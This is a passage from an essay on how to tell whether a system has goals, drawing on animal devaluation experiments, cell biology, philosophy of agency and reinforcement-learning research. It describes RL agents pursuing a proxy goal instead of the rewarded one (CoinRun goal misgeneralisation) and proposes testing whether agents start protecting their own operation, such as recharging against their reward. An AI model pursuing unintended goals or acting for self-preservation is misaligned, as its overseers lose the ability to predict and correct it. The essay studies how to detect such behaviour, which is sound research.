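Researchers have had even more trouble inducing habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for two snacks and then eat one snack until it no longer appealed. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits, and two later replications of Tricomi's experiment also found no effect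 of longer training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans, but the claim about humans now looks doubtful.

In the two later replications, most people kept pressing for the devalued snack however long they had trained. The replicators suggested that one day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment on 107 people with money in place of food, so that responses that had earned money now lost it. Training length again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who didn't, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. This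 makes it much more likely that people in the earlier replications kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. It doesn't show that people lack habits, since these participants had plenty of time to think before pressing.

Heyes and Dickinson had warned about false negatives of this kind. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how hard they work for sugar water, and find no difference. Rats do adjust their effort, but only if they have previously tasted both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. A failed test may therefore mean only that the experimenter didn't change what the animal wanted.

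An animal can also fail the test while retaining what it learned. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. Bouton's rats regained their sensitivity after a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward. If networks behave similarly, a devaluation score could rise during training and then fall, and testing only the final checkpoint would miss the rise.

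### Cells, plants and an attractant that isn't food

No cell or plant is known to have passed this test, and hardly anyone has come close to running it. The test requires an action that the organism has learned because of the action's results. The better evidence of conditioning in single cells, such as the *Paramecium* that came to react to a vibration before a shock, involves events that occur whatever the cell does. Learning to escape from a tube would qualify, but the claim that *Stentor* had learned this failed when experimenters moved the exit.

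The bacteria that Lee and McShea scored for persistence show what failing this test might look like. Their "goal" was MeAsp, an indigestible chemical relative of aspartate, an amino acid that *E. coli* can use. Both chemicals act on the same receptor. In nature, a signal from that receptor usually means something nutritious is nearby, so it is a good proxy cue. In the channel, the bacteria followed the signal even though it didn't indicate food.

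Swimming towards MeAsp, which the cells cannot use, does not show that they have no goal. Rats will work for saccharin, which has no calories, but they stop if it makes them ill. Pursuing something useless shows which signal controls the behaviour, but not whether the organism would respond to a change in the outcome's value. Testing that in *E. coli* would mean pairing MeAsp with something harmful, removing the harmful thing, and seeing whether the cells still swam up a MeAsp gradient. They probably would, because the only memory in the pathway from receptor to motor is a record of recent concentration, which cannot store an association between MeAsp and harm.

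### Is the test too strict?

By this standard, a neutrophil, a migrating salmon and a commuter driving home on autopilot might all lack goals. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought the test was too strict for animals, partly because it ignores how animals evolved and live. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that no single model fits every case and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action.

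Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution makes reflexes look sensible in the environments that shaped them. People are tempted to read intentions even into sunflowers turning toward the light, so anyone who holds that intentions are real must say what evidence would show that a behaviour is not intentional. Heyes and Dickinson propose observing the behaviour where the usual relation between action and result no longer holds.

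Allen and Bekoff discussed chicks that could reach a food bowl only by walking away from it. The chicks kept approaching the bowl but still got food about 30 percent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a reasonable but mistaken belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a visual signal meant food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked the signal. Over 40 trials, the pigeon twice pecked and lost the food, gradually stopped pecking, got food again, and went back to pecking. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it restored the pecking. One pigeon is a small sample, but a reflexive attraction to anything that signals food explains this cycle much better than a belief about pecking does.

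The reply is a good objection to inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour that succeeds in nature, but a weaker argument that devaluation is the only adequate test. The chemotactic mirages that lured amoebae toward a small well of attractant also put the cells in unusual surroundings and, without any devaluation, showed which signal they followed. Which outcome or cue the behaviour tracks is therefore a separate question from whether the behaviour changes when that outcome loses its value. Most of the experiments on neural networks have addressed only the first question.

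### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known of these experiments used CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

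An agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so the null baseline is high. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The persistence formula gives (0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550), or about 0.08. Even that small excess may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken the 59 percent as evidence that the agent had a moderate tendency to pursue the coin.

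More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to collect coins placed elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training and so guides changes to the policy. The reward was for the coin, but the critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's policy was to go right, so a tester who inferred its goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

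In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99 percent of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can end with that policy. This proves only that misgeneralisation is possible, but it also happened in their experiments. With ordinary training, mice pursued the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of training levels. In a version where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in 1 percent of levels was enough to stop the mice pursuing the dish.

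Their remedy was to train more often on levels where the agent's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is large. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried worked even when only 1 percent of the training levels had the cheese away from the corner. The approach did worse in a game with keys and chests, where it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts and the estimates were often wrong.

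Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent's whole history shapes what it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, some with one target and others with a second target after the first. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They gave every object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training didn't require such orderly choices, since it never involved a choice between two rewarded objects. But this doesn't establish that the agents valued anything, because an agent that reflexively steers toward crosses, and more weakly toward red things, would produce equally orderly choices.

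Agents also stayed attracted to features of the first target after training on the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. When the targets shared a feature, agents learned less about the second target's new features, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. So a new goal can appear at one checkpoint while the old one remains.

### Devaluing a reward that the network can't see

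Researchers have simulated devaluation, but rarely in the form that rats face. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* changes a food reward from +1 to −1 after moderate or extensive training. Its model was designed to contain both a habitual and a goal-directed process, so it can help to explain rats' behaviour but can't show whether training alone would produce goal-directed control. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* comes closer. Its agent learned to prefer the left exit of a T-shaped maze, and the researchers cut the reward there to zero after 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Longer training made the agent slower to change. But this measures relearning, because the agent kept training on the new rewards, like a rat given bad pellets for pressing. Researchers don't seem to have published results from the unrewarded test on a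 series of checkpoints.

Copying the rat experiment directly wouldn't work on most agents. The rat tastes the pellet and feels ill, but the CoinRun agent sees the screen and never its reward, which only the training procedure uses, to adjust the weights. If testers freeze the weights and change the coin's reward from 10 to −10, the network's inputs stay the same, so the agent will behave exactly as before and fail the test, however it chooses its actions.

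One solution is to let the agent observe what outcomes are worth. For example, a grid-world agent could have a memory, a display that shows the value of the last fruit it ate, and weights that stay fixed throughout the test. One door leads to apples and the other to pears, and the doors swap at random between runs, so the agent has to try both to learn which is which. Testers then move it to a closed room where the display shows −1 when it eats an apple. They put it back in front of the doors, with the fruit gone and the display blank, and record which door it chooses. In half the runs, they devalue pears instead.

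Manusky and colleagues' index suits this design. It divides responses for the devalued outcome by responses for both outcomes, so 0.5 means that devaluation had no effect. Suppose three successive checkpoints score 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20 on 400 choices each. The standard error near 0.5 is 0.025, so only the third shows a real effect. An untrained network provides the null baseline. To test contingency degradation, testers would keep the fruit's value unchanged but give out apples whichever door the agent chose, which should make it prefer the pear door.

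After the test, testers should also offer the agent an apple directly, a check suggested by the human experiments. If it eats the apple, the devaluation failed, and its choice of door can't show whether it acted from habit. Testers should also use fruits whose value never changed during training. Otherwise the network may have learned a ready-made response to "apples are now bad", and would pass without connecting the door to the apple and the apple to its value.

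Some agents receive their goal as an input, including those in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Testers can change that input, as long as the agent hasn't met the new combination of goal and surroundings. For an agent that observes neither goal nor reward, they could copy a checkpoint and briefly train the copy to avoid apples in a room without doors. They would then freeze its weights and test whether it also avoids the apple door. This is the closest equivalent to giving an animal lithium chloride, but the same weights control everything the network does, so the extra training might change its choice of door for reasons unrelated to apples. To measure that effect, testers could train a second copy for just as long to avoid a different fruit.

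In each of these designs, the testers decide what makes an outcome bad for the network, whereas illness is bad for a rat regardless of what anyone decides.

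## Whether the goal must serve the system's own survival

Illness threatens the processes that keep a rat alive, but eating a simulated apple marked −1 poses no comparable threat to the network controlling the agent. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference is decisive, because in their view a system has a goal only if pursuing it helps keep that system in existence. This criterion would exclude the thermostat, which gains nothing from a warm room, without requiring a cut-off on persistence.

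### Three conditions and a bacterium

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to have individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for minimal cases, so their definition also gives conditions for a system to have a goal of its own.

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so. It must be a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. A bacterium qualifies because its metabolism builds its membrane and proteins, which keep the metabolism going. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds the grouping useful, and Barandiaran and colleagues think the same is often true of robots.

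Interactional asymmetry means that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. The system doesn't have to supply the energy. A gliding bird, for example, steers while the wind carries it. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes the other, and the asymmetry lies in an extra equation, Δp = H(S), by which S also alters p, a condition of their interaction. When a diver jumps off a cliff, p is contact with the ground. For a bacterium, p could be the direction in which its flagella turn, which determines whether it runs or tumbles. A bacterium that only drifts with the current doesn't meet the asymmetry requirement.

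Normativity means that the system regulates its behaviour by a standard that its own organisation sets, so it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient but follow no such standard. A swimming bacterium meets this criterion because moving toward food helps maintain the processes that make it up.

Barandiaran and colleagues' example is limited to a bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming. In the simple model of the *E. coli* pathway, however, receptor activity returns to the same value regardless of how much the cell needs food. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem with a fixed norm, independent of the agent's current state, acts as an external constraint on the agent. Taken strictly, this would disqualify the best-understood case of bacterial food-seeking, but they leave the status of such reflexes open. Experimenters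 could compare starved and well-fed cells in the same gradient. If hunger makes no difference, the pathway works much like a thermostat with a fixed setting.

### Activity that maintains its own conditions

*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) identifies an organism's goal with the conditions of existence that its own activity helps to maintain. A heart's contractions, for example, circulate the blood that sustains the body, which in turn maintains the heart, whereas a knife's cutting does not help to maintain the knife.

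Mossio and Bich deny that the water cycle has a goal, even though its causes form a circle in which rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and lakes feed the clouds that bring rain. They distinguish processes from constraints, which direct a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does in a reaction. In an organism, enzymes direct reactions that produce other enzymes, and the constraints depend on one another for their continued existence. They call this *closure of constraints*. The water cycle lacks it because the cycle doesn't produce the slope of the ground that directs a river. Rivers do dig their own beds, but the cycle would continue if they didn't.

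A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises its wax and draws in oxygen. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as producing a constraint on itself. Mossio and Bich accept that if it does, the flame has a minimal goal of its own, although its parts have no functions.

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a similar problem about autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up their own production. He argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis, an earlier theory of organisms as self-producing systems, but has no goal. Mossio and Bich expect that any real chemical network with full closure would be complex enough to be nearly alive. This may be true, but it makes their account hard to refute, because any non-living counterexample can be reclassified as nearly alive.

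*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) separates goal-directedness from agency. In its account, a goal-directed system tends to maintain the organisation it needs to stay viable, while an agent also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. A simple cell could then have a goal without being an agent. A thermostat wouldn't have a goal of its own, because its user sets the temperature it maintains.

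### Habits and the A-not-B error

Barandiaran and Rama look for self-maintenance in behaviour as well as metabolism. Each time an animal repeats a habit, it strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that produce it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that the animal gains norms of its own when many habits depend on one another, because an action can then support or damage the whole network of habits.

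Habits have almost the opposite role on the sensorimotor view from the one they have in devaluation experiments. When an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it dislikes, its pressing still follows a norm on this view, because repetition sustains the habit.

Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the view with the A-not-B error, which infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again.

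The error becomes more frequent with more trials at A. If the experimenter then moves the infant to the other side of the table, which reverses left and right, the infant still reaches to the same side of its body and finds the toy at B. This fits a habit of reaching in one direction better than a belief that the toy is still at A.

Barandiaran and Rama interpret the error as a conflict between this habit and the goal of getting the toy. They cite several experiments to argue that the infant still pursues the toy. Infants change course when someone moves the box they are heading for, and they look at adults more after a failed search. The strongest evidence would be that infants try B after failing to find the toy, without waiting for a new trial, but Barandiaran and Rama have only private reports from psychologists that some infants do this.

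### Mistakes as a criterion

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) hold in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activities share the feature that they can go right or wrong. An organism can act too late, in the wrong place, or in response to the wrong thing. Many such mistakes occur because organisms respond to what Hill and colleagues call markers, which are much the same as proxy cues.

Blood clotting is their main example. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injury only indirectly, by responding to a repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that injury exposes to the blood. A fatty deposit in an artery can present the same sequence, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

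That clot is a mistake if the goal is to stop bleeding, but not if the goal is to form a clot wherever the sequence appears. The philosophers Matthen and Levy raised a related problem in 1984 about autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body. They argued that Nagel's account would have to treat the body's destruction as the goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy an infection, but the system can't distinguish the body's markers from those of an infectious agent. This interpretation is sensible, but it relies on already knowing what the immune system is for. The possibility of mistakes therefore can't identify a goal by itself.

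Correcting errors is better evidence that a system has a goal than behaving in ways that help it survive. A young male zebra finch practises his father's song thousands of times while learning it. Dopamine neurons in his brain become more active when an attempt comes closer to that song, even without an outside reward. The experimenter doesn't have to decide which attempts are better, because the bird's brain already responds to the difference.

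### When success harms the system

Organisms also pursue things that harm them. The worm *C. elegans* finds edible bacteria by smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. The 2009 definition requires that a change in behaviour help maintain some of the system's own processes. Read literally, it makes the worm an agent when it crawls toward food but not when it crawls the same way toward a pathogen, even though the normativity condition was supposed to allow for failure.

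The obvious fix is to require that the behaviour *usually* helps, but this would make goals depend on the worm's past or on how other worms fare. The organisational account was meant to identify goals from how an organism works now.

Reproduction is a bigger problem because an organism can die even when it succeeds. A Pacific salmon that reaches its home stream spawns and dies. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses and possibly ecosystems, may have closure, so they could argue that spawning maintains a larger system. But if that system is the lineage, they move closer to the evolutionary accounts they criticise for neglecting the individual organism. Hill and colleagues accept that self-sacrifice, although it may help a colony survive, shows that not every goal is a survival goal.

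A homing torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds, but the organisational account is still compatible with the torpedo being directed at a ship. Mossio and Bich call the purposes of artefacts *extrinsic*, meaning they come from a designer or user. Barandiaran and Rama accept calling artefacts "goal-directed" but reserve "teleological" for systems that maintain themselves. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose goal it is rather than how the torpedo behaves when the ship turns.

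### A network with nothing to lose

On the strict view, ordinary training can't give a network a goal of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in agency between living and artificial systems. It places artificial systems high on computational complexity but low on agency, because people can copy, pause or reset them without any loss to the systems.

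Solé and colleagues also propose a formula. Let V measure how far a system is from irreversible breakdown, and let J(π) be the expected total of V over some period under policy π. Agency is then the sensitivity of J to changes in the policy:

A = |∂J/∂π|

If J is 8 for a bacterium that swims toward food and 5 for one that swims at random (invented values), the choice of policy matters to the bacterium's survival. But a network's stored weights survive whether or not its agent reaches the marked square, so J is the same for every policy and A is zero, before and after training.

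The formula measures what is at stake in a situation better than it measures goal-directedness. If an untrained network controls a robot that breaks down permanently when its battery runs out, J depends heavily on the policy even though the network has learned nothing. The formula can also assign no agency to a perfectly adapted cell. If a bacterium survives longest at one tumble per second and J varies smoothly around that rate, the derivative there is zero. Comparing J across different policies, as in the example, would avoid the second problem but not the first.

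Neural networks can qualify more easily under the sensorimotor view because it doesn't require metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues already held that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions don't mention being alive, and considers whether systems made up of people and machines could be autonomous agents.

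A checkpoint with fixed weights is a poor candidate for having self-sustaining habits, since nothing it does can strengthen or weaken them. A network still undergoing reinforcement learning is a better candidate, because its policy affects which situations it encounters, and those situations affect how training changes the policy. An agent that always turns left, for example, never gets the experience that might teach it to turn right, so the habit helps to preserve itself. To find out whether such habits also sustain one another, researchers could disrupt one during training and see whether the others restore it. Even if they did, the reward would still come from outside the network.

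If the strict view is right, then arguably no checkpoint has a goal of its own, so there is no point in training at which such goals first appear. A rise in persistence would show only that the network had become better at serving its makers' purposes. The strict view also has an advantage over the behavioural criteria, because it explains why an outcome can be bad for an organism whatever an observer thinks.

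The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level weren't pursuing their designers' purposes, and on the strict view they had no goals of their own. The division between extrinsic and intrinsic goals therefore has no obvious place for the behaviour that developers most need to detect. A robot that has learned to seek lamps will abandon its charger whether or not lamps matter to its survival. The strict view may be right about what makes a goal belong to a system, but it doesn't address how to detect such behaviour.

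It does suggest that testers could also measure whether a network starts to protect its own operation. They could give an agent a rechargeable battery and a task that it can finish without recharging, then look for the checkpoint at which it begins to recharge anyway, even though this lowers its reward. Recharging might just be a habit left over from longer tasks, so testers should include a charger that visibly doesn't work. An agent that recharges from habit would probably visit that one too.

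## Whether calling a cell goal-directed explains anything

Someone who only wants to predict a robot's behaviour may not care whether its goals are its own. Levin and Resnik (2026) base their criterion on this practical attitude in *Mind Everywhere*. They hold that a system has a goal whenever people can predict and control it well using tools for goal-seeking systems, such as control theory and behavioural science. They also hold that a goal-directed description gains support if it leads researchers to discover abilities they would not have found by studying the molecules alone.

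### Disturbing the system to see which tools work

Levin and Resnik treat a claim about a cell's intelligence as a hypothesis about how best to influence the cell. A clock changes its behaviour only when somebody moves its parts, while a dog also responds to training and a person to arguments. Researchers have to place a system on this scale by disturbing it and seeing which methods work, because observation alone isn't enough, however complicated the behaviour looks.

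A system needs persistence and plasticity to count as even minimally goal-directed. A thermostat qualifies, but a lump of granite doesn't. Levin and Resnik's version of plasticity also requires that the goal can change, as it does when someone turns a thermostat's dial. A ball in a bowl seems to fail this requirement because the bowl's shape fixes where the ball comes to rest, though a sceptic could reply that tilting the bowl is much like turning a dial.

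Levin and Resnik's full list has 26 characteristics. The simplest concern reaching one goal by several routes, including new ones. Others concern taking in information, learning from it and building a model of the world, or managing many goals at once through priorities and plans. The most complex, such as abstract reasoning and morality, belong mostly to people. Levin and Resnik deny that goal-directedness has necessary and sufficient conditions, yet they make two items on the list compulsory.

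Some researchers also judge whether cells have a goal by how much a small intervention achieves. In one experiment, a 24-hour drug treatment started a frog's leg regrowing, and the growth continued for a year and a half without anyone directing individual cells. This is weak evidence of a goal, because a small trigger can have a large effect without one, as when a dropped match burns down a forest. It would be stronger evidence if the cells still produced a leg after something disturbed them during regrowth.

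### Worms that grow a barium-tolerant head

One of Levin and Resnik's main cases is planaria, flatworms that can regrow lost body parts. Barium chloride blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes. A planarian placed in it loses its head and then grows a new one that tolerates barium. Levin and Resnik describe the worm's cells as solving a problem completely new to them by finding a handful of genes whose increased activity lets the head survive.

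The goal-directed description identifies what the worm restores (a working head) while its gene activity changes. It doesn't predict which genes will change their activity, but it raises the question of how the cells find the right genes among so many.

A 2019 study from Levin's laboratory pooled genetic material from several worms, which hides any differences between them. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, therefore examined worms one at a time to see whether each adapts to barium in its own way. They placed 50 worms in barium solution and 35 in plain water, each in its own dish. After 23 days they measured gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six intact worms from plain water, and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

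The tail pieces were a control to separate the effects of barium from those of regrowth. The 2019 study had no such control, so the increase it found in the ion channel TRPMa could have come from regeneration. In the new study, 132 of about 39,700 genes differed in activity between the barium worms and the intact ones, and 42 of these also differed in the worms grown from tails. About two thirds of the changes therefore look specific to barium. The control isn't ideal, because a tail piece has to rebuild much more than a head. Worms decapitated in plain water would have been a closer match.

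Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar gene activity, and the other two formed a possible second group. The barium worms also did not vary significantly more than the intact ones. We might expect different worms to reach different solutions if each conducted its own search, but Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data don't fit a large number of individually discovered solutions. Only two gene transcripts differed consistently between worms that regrew their heads alone and worms that did so in groups of 30.

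This uniformity fits a ready-made stress response at least as well as it fits a search. Genes linked to heavy-metal stress, including stress from copper and cadmium, were more active in the main group than in the other two worms, so the cells may have been reusing an old defence. But some worms died, and the researchers analysed only those that had fully regenerated. Any failed solutions are therefore missing from the data, just as bacteria that wandered too long were missing from Lee and McShea's plasticity scores.

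In this case, the goal description raised a question and gave experimenters a reason to examine the worms individually. Our knowledge of how the new head might tolerate barium comes from the molecular description. The goal description would be more useful if it predicted something that a fixed stress response would not produce. For example, experimenters could block one of the changes that tolerance depends on. A fixed response should then fail, but cells that can produce a working head in different ways should sometimes still succeed.

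### The case against goals as explanations

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that treating organisms as agents adds nothing to experimental biology, except in the case of humans and perhaps other animals with complex nervous systems. They mainly target the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, which is a stronger claim than Levin and Resnik's. Levin and Resnik accept that every goal-directed process has a physical mechanism, but several of DiFrisco and Gawne's arguments still apply to their view.

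The most serious objection is that goal explanations are circular. If we say that a wound heals because the body has the goal of closing it, and our only evidence for the goal is that wounds usually close, we can't use the goal to predict when healing will fail or to explain why. Similarly, if a stem cell dies instead of specialising, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it missed its goal or reached it. Animals and plants also tend toward death from many starting points and despite disturbances, yet biologists don't regard death as their goal.

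DiFrisco and Gawne think natural selection provides the missing standard for identifying goals. Except where human-like cognition is involved, they take an organism's goals to be the outcomes that past selection favoured, so "goal-directed" is only another word for "adapted". They ask what evidence could support attributing any other goal to a cell.

Critics also object to describing cells as making choices. *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is available and glucose is scarce. One can call this a decision, or say that the cell's chemistry has two stable states and that sugar levels switch it from one to the other. The second description comes with equations that researchers can test. Heated fluids also switch between stable patterns of flow, so counting such a switch as a choice would mean that fluids make choices too.

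Levin and Resnik appeal to evolutionary continuity, noting that the ion channels and chemical signals that brains use are far older than brains. DiFrisco and Gawne reply to such arguments that the wingless ancestors of birds did not fly at all, even to a lesser degree. This is a good objection to inferring shared abilities from shared parts, but it is less effective against the claim that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because persistence, unlike the flight of a wingless animal, can be small and still measurably above zero.

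Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, thinks the critics have mistaken agency, a phenomenon to be explained, for a rival theory. We keep the concept of photosynthesis even though light absorption and electron transfer explain it, and the concept of melting even though hydrogen bonds explain it. He adds that natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not when a fox will give up or which way the hare will turn. Selection also gave animals eyes, and we still need optics to explain how they work.

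Ball is right about selection, but DiFrisco and Gawne already leave how behaviour works to the study of mechanisms. His comparison with photosynthesis also assumes that agency is a single phenomenon, and Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is one. Ball shows that goal-directedness could be a real phenomenon with an ordinary mechanism. We don't yet know whether the cases have enough in common to support a general theory.

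### From useful to real

The argument from usefulness is that if describing cells as goal-directed keeps leading to discoveries, the best explanation is that they really are goal-directed. Levin and Resnik come close to making this argument when they say that if methods developed for brains work on plant roots or bacterial colonies, scientists must accept those roots and colonies as genuine subjects of behavioural science.

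Defining goals by usefulness limits what they can explain. If having a goal just means that goal-based tools work on a system, the goal can't explain why they work. If it means something more, the tools' success is only evidence of a goal, and we still need to specify what having a goal means.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, avoid the problem by asking two separate questions. The first is whether something is a candidate for having goals. To answer it, they imagine moving the thing to a random place within its normal surroundings and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. Many cells pass, as do most whole organisms and honeybee colonies. Genes and hearts fail because they work only in a particular position within a larger system. The second question is whether an explanation in terms of goals would help. Such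 an explanation may be shorter and suggest good hypotheses even for something that isn't a candidate, but it may also leave out important details and mislead.

Okasha gives an example of a misleading goal-directed description. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to scan the ground and plan a route first. Experiments showed that they instead follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. The idea that the spider plans may have been a useful hypothesis to test, and it would correctly predict many successful hunts, but it is false. The fact that a description leads to good experiments is therefore only weak evidence that it is true, and correct predictions in tests designed to disprove it are better evidence.

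Evolutionary biologists often explain an animal's traits as if the animal were an agent trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Okasha argues that this works because most of an organism's traits serve that one end, which he calls unity of purpose. The explanation fails when that unity breaks down. For example, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite reach its next host, and a biologist who treats the ant as a single agent will misunderstand its behavior. When the agent description does work, it is evidence that the organism's traits share a purpose, but not that the organism wants anything. A worker honeybee that eats other workers' eggs behaves as if it wanted the queen's offspring reared instead, though in Okasha's view it is only obeying hormonal impulses.

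In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires agency to be indispensable to an explanation, which is a higher standard than usefulness. Describing cells as having minds doesn't seem to meet it. Researchers used control theory to identify integral feedback in *E. coli*, without assuming that the bacterium has a mind. They could analyze the planarian in the same way, with a workable balance of ions as the set point and gene activity as the means of correction. Levin and Resnik themselves concede that homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions, might be best explained without mentioning agency or intelligence.

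Their best argument for going further is that psychology has methods that control theory lacks. They cite work on Pavlovian conditioning in gene networks and hope to condition cells' responses to drugs in a similar way. An engineer might never have thought to try this. But one can use Pavlov's procedure on a cell without believing that the cell has a mind, and a phototransistor has passed a version of the same test. Usefulness is fairly good evidence for set points and error correction in cells, but much weaker evidence for anything mental.

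### A threshold that depends on the observer

Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency "observer-dependent (not objective)", but they also say researchers should judge descriptions by their objective benefits. These statements are compatible because whether a description helps a particular observer is a matter of fact, even though it depends on what other tools that observer has.

Before biologists knew the chemistry of *E. coli*, "it swims toward food" predicted its movements well. A model of its receptors now predicts more, including that the bacterium will swim toward an attractant it can't digest. If a system has a goal only when the goal description is the best one available, then *E. coli* stopped having a goal when biologists developed the better model. Levin and Resnik can avoid this result by requiring only that the description work well. They would then have to say how well,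 and even a strict standard would count a ball in a bowl of honey as having a goal, because "it goes to the bottom" predicts its behavior perfectly.

The problem is more serious for neural networks, because a tester who has a checkpoint can run it to find out what it will do in a given situation. A goal description never makes that tester's predictions more accurate, before or after training. It can only save effort or summarise behaviour across situations that nobody has run yet. How useful it looks also depends on what it is compared with. "The agent goes to the marked square" might predict behaviour better than random guessing early in training, but better than a list of memorised routes only much later. The two comparisons would place the onset of goal-directedness at different points in training.

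If usefulness is the criterion, biology gives researchers no natural first moment of goal-directedness to look for in a network. Ice melts at a definite temperature, but nobody has found a similar point for agency, so Ball's comparison with melting may not extend that far. Even persistence and plasticity, the minimum that Levin and Resnik require, come in degrees. Testers would have to choose their tools, the rival description and the cut-off before examining the checkpoints, and those choices would partly determine when goal-directedness appeared to begin. Usefulness could still rise suddenly, however, and if several reasonable sets of choices place the rise in the same stretch of training, the choice among them matters much less.

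## Scoring a system by how well a goal predicts it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Levin and Resnik's criterion is similar. AI researchers have turned this kind of test into a calculation, so testers have to state which goals they are considering and what they are comparing them with.

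### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each kind gives the observed behaviour some probability. If G is the average probability under the agent descriptions, D the average under the device descriptions, and both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

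P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

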